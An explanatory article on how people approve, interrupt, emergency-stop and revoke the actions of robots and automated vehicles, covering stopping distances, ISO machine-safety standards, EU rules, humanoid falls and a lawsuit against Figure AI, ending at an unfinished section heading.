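# Human checks, emergency stops and revocation in robots and automated vehicles

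## Before, during and after: when a person can intervene in a machine's action

People who run, work beside or regulate robots and automated vehicles can intervene with a start button, a brake pedal, an emergency switch or a permit that an authority can withdraw. For safety, the most important difference between these methods is when they work. A refusal before a robot arm moves prevents the movement, a refusal during the movement may prevent the rest of it, and a refusal afterwards can prevent only later movements.

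### Three periods

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to carry a box from a shelf to a pallet. In a *pre-execution check*, a person looks at the planned movement before the arm moves and allows or refuses it. If the person refuses, the box stays on its shelf.

Once the arm is moving, it is too late for approval, and the person has to stop or redirect it. Such an *interruption* requires somebody who notices the trouble, a control within reach, and enough time for the machine to respond. The best-known kind is the *emergency stop*, which a person triggers with a single action, such as pressing a button. A safeguard such as a light curtain or a scanner triggers a *protective stop* automatically. Engineers also sort stops into categories by whether and when the motors lose power.

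After the box has landed, a person can no longer approve or interrupt the movement. They can still use *revocation*, which means withdrawing the permission or the software behind the movement so that the robot does not repeat it.

Two things complicate all these cases. First, one action can contain others. A person who approves a twenty-minute car journey has checked the journey before it began, but has not checked the swerve in minute twelve and can only interrupt it. Second, a machine can finish moving before its action causes harm. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for the safety of robots and other "physical AI", give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The handover goes smoothly and the arm comes to rest, but the toddler can still get hurt. An emergency stop on the robot would not help at that point, though a parent in the room could take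 the knife away.

### Four things that people speak of taking back

People talk about taking back an order, a licence, an update or a mistake, but taking back each one works quite differently.

A *command* that the machine has not yet executed is the easiest to withdraw, because the cancellation only has to arrive before the movement starts. A *permission to operate*, such as a robotaxi company's permit, can also be revoked, after which the company must keep its cars off the road. A *software version* can be replaced with an older or corrected one. None of these withdrawals changes what the machine has already done, and a *physical effect* cannot be revoked.

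Physical effects vary in how far a person can reverse them afterwards. Someone can put a misplaced box back on its shelf. That takes time and energy, and it is a new action with its own risks (the box may fall), but the result is close enough to the original state that most people would call the mistake undone. An injury can't be undone in this way, even if a surgeon repairs the broken leg and an insurer pays for it. Some cases lie in between. A tow truck can clear a stalled car from a fire station's exit in ten minutes, but the people waiting for the fire engine will still have lost those ten minutes.

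Even the three revocable things may be slow to revoke when the machine has a body. Alt and colleagues argue that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots may require people to go to many warehouses, hospitals and private homes, and that this work limits how fast any intervention can spread. Permanently connecting every robot to a network would be quicker, but they expect it to create security and privacy problems. They present their list of risks as current intuitions and do not measure how large the difficulty is.

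### Which verb fails

The four-way distinction helps in reading the principle of interruptibility, which AI researchers and officials endorsed in 2026. Under this principle, human operators should be able to "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an AI agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), came out of a meeting in Singapore that May and lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Interruptibility is one of ten principles in a companion report on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions as well as producing text.

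Three of the four verbs, *pause*, *redirect* and *stop*, carry over fairly easily to robots and cars. They apply to an action that is still running, and they need time to take effect and a tolerable paused state, which a car halfway across a railway line does not have. *Reverse* does not carry over as well. It makes sense for an unexecuted command, a permission or a software version. For a physical effect, it sometimes means performing a second action that roughly cancels the first, as with the box, but it has no meaning for an injury.

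The principle applies most naturally to software, where actions can often be reversed. Bengio and colleagues give whoever controls an agent's environment the duty to halt the agent and, when necessary, revert its effects on that environment. They cite a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that calls for mandatory undo and rollback mechanisms, and a Google Cloud review that proposes "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions into chunks that a person can reverse as one unit. A computer can keep a copy of a file's earlier state, which is not possible for a street. The same problem affects Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to press a stop button and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". A bank clerk can discard a credit score, but a motor command may already have produced a movement before anyone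 can reverse it.

When an action can't be reversed, the check beforehand matters more. Bengio and colleagues want human decisions at defined points, with closer checks on actions that are riskier or harder to reverse. They cite guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority that names irreversible actions as one of four triggers for human approval. They also acknowledge a weakness in this remedy, which the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both describe as approval fatigue. Users get used to confirmation prompts and start to approve without looking. Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. Moving human effort from before the action to during it seems reasonable when a bad edit takes one click to undo, but with a moving machine its value depends on how much time the person has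 to interrupt.

### The point of no return

The *point of no return* is the moment after which no available intervention can prevent the physical outcome. It comes earlier when the available interventions are slower.

A braking car shows this most simply. Suppose that the car travels at speed *v*, that a delay *t* passes between the appearance of an obstacle and the start of braking, and that the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate *a*. During the delay the car covers a distance of *vt*. Braking to a standstill takes *v/a* seconds, and since the speed falls evenly from *v* to zero, the average speed over that time is *v*/2, which gives a braking distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is therefore

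d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and braking at 7 metres per second squared covers about 13.8 metres while braking, whether a human or a machine applies the brakes. Assuming a delay of 1.5 seconds for a human driver and 0.3 seconds for a machine, the car travels another 20.8 metres or 4.2 metres, respectively, before braking starts. The total stopping distance is therefore about 34.6 metres with the human driver and 17.9 metres with the machine. These are round figures for illustration, and real delays vary a good deal.

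If a stationary obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, both the human driver and the machine can stop in time. At 15 metres neither can, although braking still reduces the impact speed. Between 17.9 and 34.6 metres, only the machine can avoid the collision by braking. At 25 metres, for example, the human driver has about four metres left when the brakes come on, and the car hits the obstacle at roughly 42 km/h. A person who watches the machine drive and reacts only when the obstacle appears can't prevent the collision by braking in this range, because the watcher also takes 1.5 seconds to react.

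The gap between human and machine stopping distances widens with speed. Doubling the speed to 100 km/h quadruples the braking distance to about 55 metres and doubles the distance covered during the delay, so a human needs about 97 metres to stop and a machine about 63.

The formula leaves out steering, wet roads and moving obstacles. It also measures the delay from the moment the obstacle appears, so it underrates good drivers, who often slow down before anything is in their way. And the machine's short delay helps only if the machine recognises what is in front of it. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed a case in which it did not. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco who had entered its lane about 6.6 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car sent its braking command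 only 0.25 seconds before the impact, which was too late. A person who started reacting when the pedestrian entered the lane, with a delay of 1.5 seconds, would not have touched the brake before the collision. But the pedestrian had been in visible trouble in the next lane for several seconds, and Koopman notes that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation.

### Who drives, and who has to stop the car

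How much of this burden falls on a person depends on the kind of automation. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines an *automated driving system* (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. An ADS may work only under certain conditions, such as one city, dry weather or low-speed motorway traffic, and these make up its *operational design domain*.

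J3016 has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (an ADS without a restricted domain). Three of them matter most here.

| SAE level | Who drives | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person, while the system steers and controls speed | Supervise all the time and correct errors without waiting for an alert |
| 3 | The ADS, within its domain | Stay ready and respond when the ADS issues a takeover request |
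| 4 | The ADS, within its domain | Nothing; the car may be empty |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Under a regulatory text on driver assistance in EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, assistance systems never replace the driver, and only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving. At Level 2 the person must therefore be able to interrupt at any second, without a warning from the system. A Level 3 system gives a warning and can keep driving for at least several seconds after it. At Level 4 a human takeover is optional, and SAE International allows designers to block it to reduce crash risk. The stopping distances above show why a designer might do this, although it conflicts with the idea that more human control is always safer.

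A Level 4 car has to bring itself to a stop if it cannot continue and gets no helpful advice from a distant person (*remote assistance*). SAE International calls the result a *minimal risk condition*, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be objectively minimal. The car may pull off the road or return to its depot, but it may also just stop in its lane. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that less motion means less risk. This can be false on a dark motorway, for example. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) says that the condition does not qualify as a "safe state" if the remaining risk exceeds the accepted threshold.

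In a 2022 post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith distinguishes the minimal risk condition that a particular automated driving system (ADS) can attain from the one that should be expected, given the vehicle and the road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no ADS could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best that this ADS can attain, but the ADS has failed because the car itself could still have reached the shoulder. Smith argues that Level 4 becomes circular without this distinction. On his account, if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can manage, every system that manages to stop achieves it, and Level 3 disappears. This objection is hard to answer, but as Smith admits,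 his remedy requires someone to decide whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the ADS or to the rest of the car.

Regulators have so far left open where an automated vehicle should stop. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the texts, a draft regulation, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. The rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on but does not specify where. Its examples range from the traffic lane to the nearest parking spot. According to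 SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting annex, the rules do not require anyone to report a car that reaches this condition in an unsafe location.

A car that has stopped in its lane may also need to move again. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), there is a strong incentive to rejoin the traffic or try to reach the shoulder, but the attempt can itself raise the risk.

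## Factory robot cells: emergency stops, enabling switches and safe distances

Most factory robots stand on a fixed base with no traffic behind them, so stopping is nearly always safer for them than for a car. Because their designers know how far the arm reaches, how fast it moves and where people can come near it, they can calculate, in millimetres, how far away a person must be for the robot to stop in time.

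In an example cell, a robot arm picks up metal castings from a table and loads them into a milling machine. A fence with a gate for technicians surrounds the arm. A worker puts castings on the table through an opening in the fence. A light curtain, a row of parallel infrared beams, covers the opening and stops the robot if a hand breaks a beam while the arm is moving. One emergency stop button is beside the opening, and another is on the teach pendant, the handheld unit a technician uses to program the robot.

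### Setup: slow movements and a three-position switch

Before production starts, a technician has to show the robot where to grip each casting and where to put it down. To see the gripper up close, the technician often has to stand inside the fence, where the gate and light curtain offer no protection. A speed limit and an enabling switch protect the technician instead.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, limits the tool to 250 millimetres per second, or 0.9 km/h, in reduced-speed manual mode. At that speed, a technician half a metre from an approaching tool has two seconds to step back or stop it. At 2 metres per second, a plausible speed in production, the technician would have a quarter of a second. ISO 10218 also permits a faster manual mode for testing a finished program, but the technician must hold the enabling switch in that mode too.

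The switch is an *enabling device*, usually on the back of the pendant. It has three positions, and the robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard. The designers chose this arrangement because some frightened people drop what they are holding and others clench it. With a simple hold-to-run button, letting go would stop the robot, but clenching would keep it moving.

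After squeezing the switch hard, the technician must release it completely before the middle position works again. Otherwise, a hand relaxing after a fright would pass through the middle position and allow the robot to move. To move the arm, the technician must both hold the switch in the middle position and press a key for the desired movement.

An emergency stop works only if someone presses it, whereas an enabling device lets the robot move only while someone holds it, so a technician who faints or trips stops the robot without deciding to. The device is less useful when the technician has not noticed the danger and keeps holding the switch. It also does little to protect a second person in the cell, so everyone who works inside the fence during setup should carry their own enabling device.

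### The last check before automatic operation

Once the program works at low speed, the technician hands the cell over to automatic operation. This handover is the main pre-execution check in a robot cell. The technician looks for people and forgotten tools, leaves the cell, closes the gate and puts every suspended safeguard back into service. Then, from outside the fence, the technician switches the robot to automatic mode, resets the safety system and presses start. Choosing automatic mode must not set the arm moving, so that a turn of the selector key cannot start production by accident.

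ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards, treats reset and start buttons as controls whose use can immediately increase the risk. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), requires designers to check whether someone inside the protected area could reach these buttons over, through, around or under the safeguard. If a whole person fits inside, the designer must also add measures against an unexpected reset or restart, because a technician may be kneeling behind the milling machine when the gate is closed.

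This check covers the whole run rather than each movement, like the approval of a car journey. Once someone presses the start button, the arm may repeat its cycle thousands of times, and protecting people then depends on interrupting that cycle.

### Three stop categories

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories. Its American counterpart, NFPA 79, has the same three, according to the trade magazine Control Design. Makers of motor drives have their own names for the matching functions.

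| Stop category | What happens | Matching drive function | Use as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Safe Torque Off (STO) | Allowed |
| 1 | The drive slows the machine to a standstill, then removes power | Safe Stop 1 (SS1) | Allowed |
| 2 | The drive slows the machine to a standstill and keeps power on | Safe Stop 2 (SS2) | Not allowed, apart from one exception |

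A category 0 stop can be less safe than a controlled stop because cutting the power also gives up control of the movement. A heavy machine may take longer to coast to a stop than to brake under power. Control Design gives the example of a cold mill, which rolls metal sheet under high tension. A category 1 stop can lower the tension gradually, while a sudden loss of power would leave the sheet taut and at risk of breaking. In a fire, however, the magazine recommends category 0 because the electricity adds to the danger.

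Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, after which the machine should be ready to move again. Control Design excludes it for emergencies, which is the normal rule because a motor with power can start moving again if its controller fails. IEC 60204-1 allows an exception where removing power would add a hazard, as with a legged robot that falls over without it. The machine may then make a controlled stop and keep its power, provided that the control system monitors the standstill and removes power if the machine starts to move.

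The milling cell has a milder version of the problem. If the gripper holds castings with an electromagnet, an emergency stop that cut the magnet's power would drop a heavy piece of metal. The designer can avoid this by stopping the arm's motors and leaving the magnet on.

### From the button to the brake

Suppose that the worker sees a casting slipping out of the gripper and hits the button. In a typical robot arm, the following happens.

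1. The button forces electrical contacts apart and latches in the pressed position. Current normally flows through two separate circuits there, and pressing the button interrupts both. A broken wire would have the same effect, so this common fault stops the robot instead of silently disabling the button.
2. The safety controller detects that the current has gone and orders a stop. The second circuit is there in case the first one fails.
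3. In a category 1 stop, the drive uses the motors to slow each joint. In a category 0 stop it skips this step.
4. The drive blocks the signals that switch its power transistors. The motors can no longer produce torque, although some cables may still be live.
5. Springs press the brakes shut. Electricity holds these brakes open in normal operation, so they also close in a power cut and keep the arm from sagging under its own weight.

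The emergency stop on arms from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Robotics can be an STO or an SS1, and SS1 is the default, according to the company's manual page *Safety-rated Stop Function*. The protective stop can also be an SS2, which leaves the motors powered.

The manual also gives rates for dangerous failures, in which a function would not work when somebody needed it. Doosan Robotics states a rate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the emergency stop, or about one failure in 4,000 years of continuous operation. The rate for the protective stop is 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in about 640 years. These are the manufacturer's ratings for its own equipment, and they do not measure whether a person will press the button.

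When the danger has passed, someone has to pull or twist the button back out. Releasing the button must not restart the robot, only make a restart possible. A person must then reset the system and start it as separate actions.

Whoever releases an emergency stop button may not know why a colleague pressed it and may not be able to see the whole cell. For example, one worker might press the button because a casting has jammed, and a second might go in through the gate to remove it. A third might then walk past, see the pressed button and no obvious emergency, and twist it out. If releasing the button restarted the robot, the arm would move with a person beside it.

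Remote stopping makes this harder, because the person who stops or restarts the machine may be nowhere near it. Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* describes a product from the Japanese firm IDEC that lets people trigger an emergency stop from a distance. The machine then stays still until someone resets it manually, which is the usual rule for restarts. IDEC says the product protects workers in blind spots, but the article gives no accident figures to support the claim.

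### Why the button is only a backup

Doosan Robotics tells its customers to use emergency stops "as a complementary protective measure, not as a safeguard". This follows the general approach of machine safety standards. Designers should first remove hazards, then guard against the remaining ones with fences, light curtains and similar devices, and finally add an emergency stop. They may not use an emergency stop button next to an opening in place of a light curtain.

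The emergency stop has the lower failure rate of the two in Doosan's own manual, but its weak point is the person, who has to notice the danger and reach the button. If this takes one second, a tool moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before the safety circuit receives any signal, which is farther than many robot arms can reach. During setup, at 250 millimetres per second, the tool would travel 250 millimetres.

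One second is also optimistic, because it assumes the worker is already watching the robot and standing beside the button. A person whose sleeve has caught in the gripper may be unable to reach the button. Automation World mentions the related problem that nobody can safely approach a moving robot or vehicle to press a button on it.

A light curtain triggers a stop when a hand crosses its beams, without relying on anyone to notice the danger. If the curtain is far enough from the hazard, the machine has time to stop before the hand reaches it.

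The emergency button is still useful for problems that the light curtain cannot detect, such as a slipping casting, smoke from a motor or a strange noise. ISO's placement standard explicitly excludes flying parts and escaping fluids, because keeping people at a distance from the arm does not protect them from an object it throws.

### How far away the light curtain must be

The hand keeps moving while the robot stops. ISO 13855 therefore prescribes a minimum separation distance between the light curtain and the hazard. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a German maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the current notation:

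S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

*S* is the separation distance in millimetres. *K* is the person's approach speed in millimetres per second. *T* is the overall response time in seconds, from the moment the light curtain detects something until the hazard has ended. *DDS* is how far a part of the body can reach past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. *Z* is a supplement for uncertainties such as measurement errors and worn brakes.

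Many engineers still know the formula as S = KT + C, from the 2010 edition. *DDS* has replaced *C*, and IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* lists *Z* as an addition in the 2024 edition.

Pilz gives an approach speed of 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand or arm and 1,600 for a walking person. The engineer first calculates *S* with the higher speed. If the result is more than 500 millimetres, the engineer may recalculate with the lower speed, but *S* must not then fall below 500 millimetres. The lower speed is allowed at longer distances because a person there has to walk up to the machine before a quick hand movement becomes the danger.

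*DDS* depends on the gaps around and within the light curtain. According to Leuze's *Orthogonal (right-angled) approach*, the engineer works out how far someone could reach over, through and under the beams, and uses the largest distance. For reaching through, Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards* gives the expression 8 × (d − 14) for light curtains with a resolution *d* of up to 40 millimetres. The resolution is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects, so a coarser curtain lets fingers get farther in before it reacts.

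Suppose that the milling cell has a light curtain with a resolution of 30 millimetres and a total stopping time of 0.35 seconds. Suppose also that nobody can reach farther over or under the beams than through them, and that *Z* is zero. The reaching distance is then 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. With the higher approach speed, the separation distance comes to

2,000 × 0.35 + 128 = 828 mm

This is more than 500 millimetres, so the engineer may use the walking speed:

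1,600 × 0.35 + 128 = 688 mm

The light curtain must therefore stand at least 688 millimetres from the hazard zone. The stopping time accounts for 560 millimetres of this distance, and every further tenth of a second would add another 160, so a slower brake means the cell takes up more floor space. The stopping time also needs careful measurement for this reason, and Pilz says that engineers should take the highest of ten readings.

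If a colleague with a button replaced the light curtain, the total time in the same formula would rise by one second, to 1.35 seconds, to allow for the colleague's reaction. The hazard would then have to be 1,600 × 1.35 + 128 = 2,288 millimetres, or about 2.3 metres, from the opening. Even that distance would only work if the colleague never looked away.

The calculation leaves out the robot's speed because the distance runs to the edge of the hazard zone, which in a fenced cell covers all the space the moving arm can sweep through. This does not work for a machine that drives around, so the 2024 edition adds a term for the hazard's movement. For a mobile robot travelling at 2 metres per second with the same response time, the first part of this term is 700 millimetres, before the engineer allows for braking.

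These safe distances depend on people moving as the standard assumes. ISO calls its approach speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience", but they don't cover running, jumping or falling, or children under 14. Someone running towards the cell at 3 metres per second covers 1,050 millimetres in 0.35 seconds, so a safe distance of 688 millimetres would be too short.

The allowances also depend partly on judgement, and they can change. Some machines run only while the operator presses two buttons, one with each hand. According to IBF Solutions, the new edition of ISO 13855 raised the extra distance for such controls without a cover from 250 to 550 millimetres. In SICK's interview *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), the standards expert Chris Soranno traces ISO 13855 back to a European standard of 1998, so engineers were still correcting these allowances after a quarter of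 a century.

### When people would rather not press the button

An emergency stop can ruin a workpiece and leave the operator with a long restart. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people therefore tend to avoid the button and let the process run, sometimes with improvised workarounds. For example, a worker who hears a strange noise in the milling cell knows that stopping will disrupt the work, but not whether anything is wrong.

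The argument is plausible, but the chapter offers little evidence for it. In its main example, some lorry drivers switch off an automatic brake assistant because it may brake unnecessarily when a car cuts in at a motorway entrance, and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann does not measure how often or how long factory workers hesitate before an emergency stop, and he says he derived his classification of interventions by analysis, not from his own empirical studies.

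His remedy is the *intervention*, a third option between shutting a system down and leaving it alone. An intervention changes the behaviour of an automated process for a limited time, after which the process carries on as before. He arranges interventions in six levels by the mental effort they demand. At the lowest level, a driver pauses automatic parking until a group of children has passed. At the second, the driver takes over the steering for a while, and at the third, the driver changes a setting, such as the distance at which the car turns away from a tree. The system stays active in the background throughout, and either the person or the system can resume the automated process immediately.

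In the milling cell, this could be a pause button. A worker who sees a crooked casting would press the button to bring the arm to a category 2 stop, straighten the casting, and let the robot continue the same cycle. Doosan Robotics' arms already have a similar function for some protective stops. A user can resume work by pushing the arm, if the function is on and the tool is within a zone set up for collaboration with people.

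However, Herrmann's suggestion that the lorry's brake assistant should switch itself back on after a preset time does not carry over to robot cells. It is sensible for the lorry because the assistant is a safeguard, whereas a robot arm that resumes moving is a hazard. A timer cannot detect whether the worker's hand is still under the gripper, so a timed restart would bring back the danger that the restart rule exists to prevent. Herrmann would also allow designers to let the system end an intervention that might become dangerous, but in a cell, a person's stop command has to take priority over any command to start.

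With these limits, the pause button seems a good idea, and it can also help engineers find recurring problems. Herrmann wants systems to record interventions, since frequent ones suggest that the system needs a permanent change. If workers pause the cell at the same step every day, the gripper probably needs adjusting. The engineers may never find this out if workers have only an emergency button and avoid using it.

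### What standards and European law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the complete application around it. It requires robots to have both an emergency stop and a protective stop, and the emergency stop must be available in every operating mode. This edition specifies in more detail than the previous one how reliable such safety functions must be. It also includes the rules for people and robots that share a workspace, which used to be in a separate document. The standard is voluntary and has no date on which it becomes binding by itself, but manufacturers use it to show that they meet legal requirements.

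In the European Union, these requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Its health and safety annex contains most of the principles applied in the milling cell. Machines must have one or more emergency stop devices, unless a device would not reduce the risk or the machine is hand-held or hand-guided. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The stop command must last until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not trigger one. The Regulation describes emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

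Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". A conventional light curtain contains no AI, but a camera system that has learned to recognise people may count as a high-risk system if it triggers the protective stop. The words "in a safe state" are essential for such a system, because if someone halts only the camera's AI, the arm carries on without that safeguard.

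A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed how this rule applies to machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). It postponed the obligations for high-risk AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the product safety laws listed in Section A of the Act's Annex I.

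The Omnibus moved machinery from that list to Section B. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles of the Act apply directly to products in Section B, and Article 14 is not one of them. Instead, the European Commission must write the relevant high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, these additions must cover the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14 and apply by 2 August 2028.

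From January 2027, a new robot cell in the EU must have an emergency stop that meets the Machinery Regulation, whether or not the cell uses AI. The AI Act's stopping rule will apply to the cell's person-detecting camera only through the Commission's additions, up to a year and a half later. EUROGIP expects the effect to depend on the exact wording of these additions and on how well the Commission adapts the requirements to machines.

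## Humanoid robots: when cutting power makes the machine fall

A humanoid robot balances on two feet using the same motors that an emergency stop switches off, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, makes it fall. A factory robot arm stays up when its motors lose power because bolts hold its base and brakes hold its joints.

### From the button to the floor

Digit is a two-legged robot, about 1.75 metres tall, that the American company Agility Robotics builds to carry plastic totes in warehouses. Suppose Digit is standing with a tote in its arms when somebody triggers a category 0 stop.

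When the power is cut, Digit's motors stop producing torque almost immediately. The robot stands with bent legs, so they start to fold under its weight. If the joints offered no resistance, hips 0.9 metres above the floor would hit it in √(2 × 0.9/9.81), or 0.43 seconds. Friction in the gearboxes makes a real collapse somewhat slower.

Brakes on the joints would not solve the problem. Many legged robots leave them out to save weight, and a robot with locked joints is a statue on small feet. Once the statue leans too far, it topples like a pole. A uniform pole of length *L* that starts from rest with a small lean θ₀, in radians, reaches the floor after roughly

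t ≈ √(2L/3g) × ln(3.3/θ₀)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The logarithm appears because the lean grows exponentially at first: the further the pole leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. A pole of Digit's height takes about 1.8 seconds from a lean of one degree and 1.0 second from ten degrees, and its top hits the floor at about 26 km/h. A real robot bends and carries its weight unevenly, so these figures only show the scale.

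Once the motors lose torque, the person who pressed the emergency stop can't undo it in time to prevent the fall. Releasing the button only permits a restart, and a reset and restart take longer than the fall. A needless press in the milling cell might ruin a casting, but with a humanoid it could drop a machine as heavy as an adult onto the colleague it was meant to protect. Cutting power is still the lesser evil in some emergencies, such as when the robot is crushing somebody against a rack.

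### Crouching, holding still and keeping people away

One alternative is to lower the robot before removing power, which makes the stop category 1. Agility announced such a stop for Digit in March 2025. The definition of category 1 does not specify what a machine should do before power is removed, but a humanoid would most obviously crouch, kneel or sit.

Lowering the robot takes time. If its hips descend a distance *h*, speeding up at a rate *a* for the first half and slowing down at the same rate for the second, the descent lasts 2√(h/a). For 0.6 metres, a brisk descent at half of *g* takes 0.7 seconds and a gentle one at a tenth of *g* takes about 1.6 seconds. A robot in mid-step must also put its foot down first, and one carrying a tote must keep the extra weight over its feet. The motors have power and the robot is moving throughout.

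Crouching also depends on parts that may have caused the emergency. If a knee motor has failed, or the software can no longer determine which way is up, the robot may be unable to crouch. Designers can set a time limit after which the drives cut the torque regardless, but a robot still standing at that point will fall.

The robot can also stop its work and keep balancing until its battery runs out. Its arms could come to rest in a fraction of a second, and nothing would fall. This powered hold relies on the exception in IEC 60204-1, under which the control system must remove power if the machine starts to move. But a balancing robot constantly shifts its weight and takes a step when pushed. To avoid making a healthy robot fall, the limit on movement would have to be loose enough that a faulty robot could take a step or two before losing power.

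The remaining option is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, which requires extra floor space. A toppling robot reaches about its own height in any direction, and further if it is holding something. The designer must also add the distance a person can walk before the robot is down. Suppose a scanner needs 0.2 seconds to detect someone and the robot then takes 1.6 seconds to crouch. At ISO 13855's walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 2.9 metres in that time. Adding 1.75 metres for a fall gives about 4.6 metres, compared with 0.69 metres for the light curtain in the milling cell. This is a rough adaptation of the factory formula, and it leaves out any steps the robot takes towards the person. The larger distance helps explain why Agility has so far put Digit to work in areas separated from people.

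### A standard still in draft

No published ISO standard covers these choices. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 13482 does not address robots in industry.

ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill the gap. ISO defines its subject as industrial mobile robots that need active control to remain balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The definition applies regardless of the number of legs and includes robots that balance on wheels. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A second part, on building these robots into complete applications, will follow.

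ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a project page of the Serbian standards institute (ISS). By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. It still has to pass a public enquiry and a final approval stage. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If the group keeps to that schedule, the standard will be finished in mid-2028, so humanoids at work at the end of 2026 have no dedicated standard to meet.

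European standards bodies also plan to adopt the text. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* links the Serbian version of that project, approved in January 2026, to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Until the standard is ready, each manufacturer must work out how a robot that falls over when it loses power can meet the Regulation's requirement for an emergency stop that creates no new risks.

### The suit against Figure AI

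A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoids, shows how much can depend on a manufacturer's own safety work in the meantime. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued in federal court in the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

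According to the law firm DDG's summary of the complaint, Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and near misses, and that it removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without its safety staff's approval. His written recommendations included keeping a certified emergency stop. He says Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction", a few days after his most detailed warnings about the robot's force and the end of certification work.

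Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post on the suit, lists further allegations. In impact tests, one robot model allegedly produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 millimetres deep, and narrowly missed an employee. Gruendel also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers or training and without reliable emergency stop controls.

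Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel wants damages and a jury trial. The press does not appear to have reported a ruling or settlement since, and the allegations remain unproven.

To certify an emergency stop, an independent assessor normally examines the whole chain from the button to the motors and how often it might fail. For a humanoid, the assessor would also have to examine how the robot moves after the stop is triggered, because it can fall dangerously even if the stop signal is perfectly reliable.

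### When nobody can preview the movement

Gruendel's complaint concerns the robot's body and its controls. Many new robots add another difficulty, because a learned model chooses their movements.

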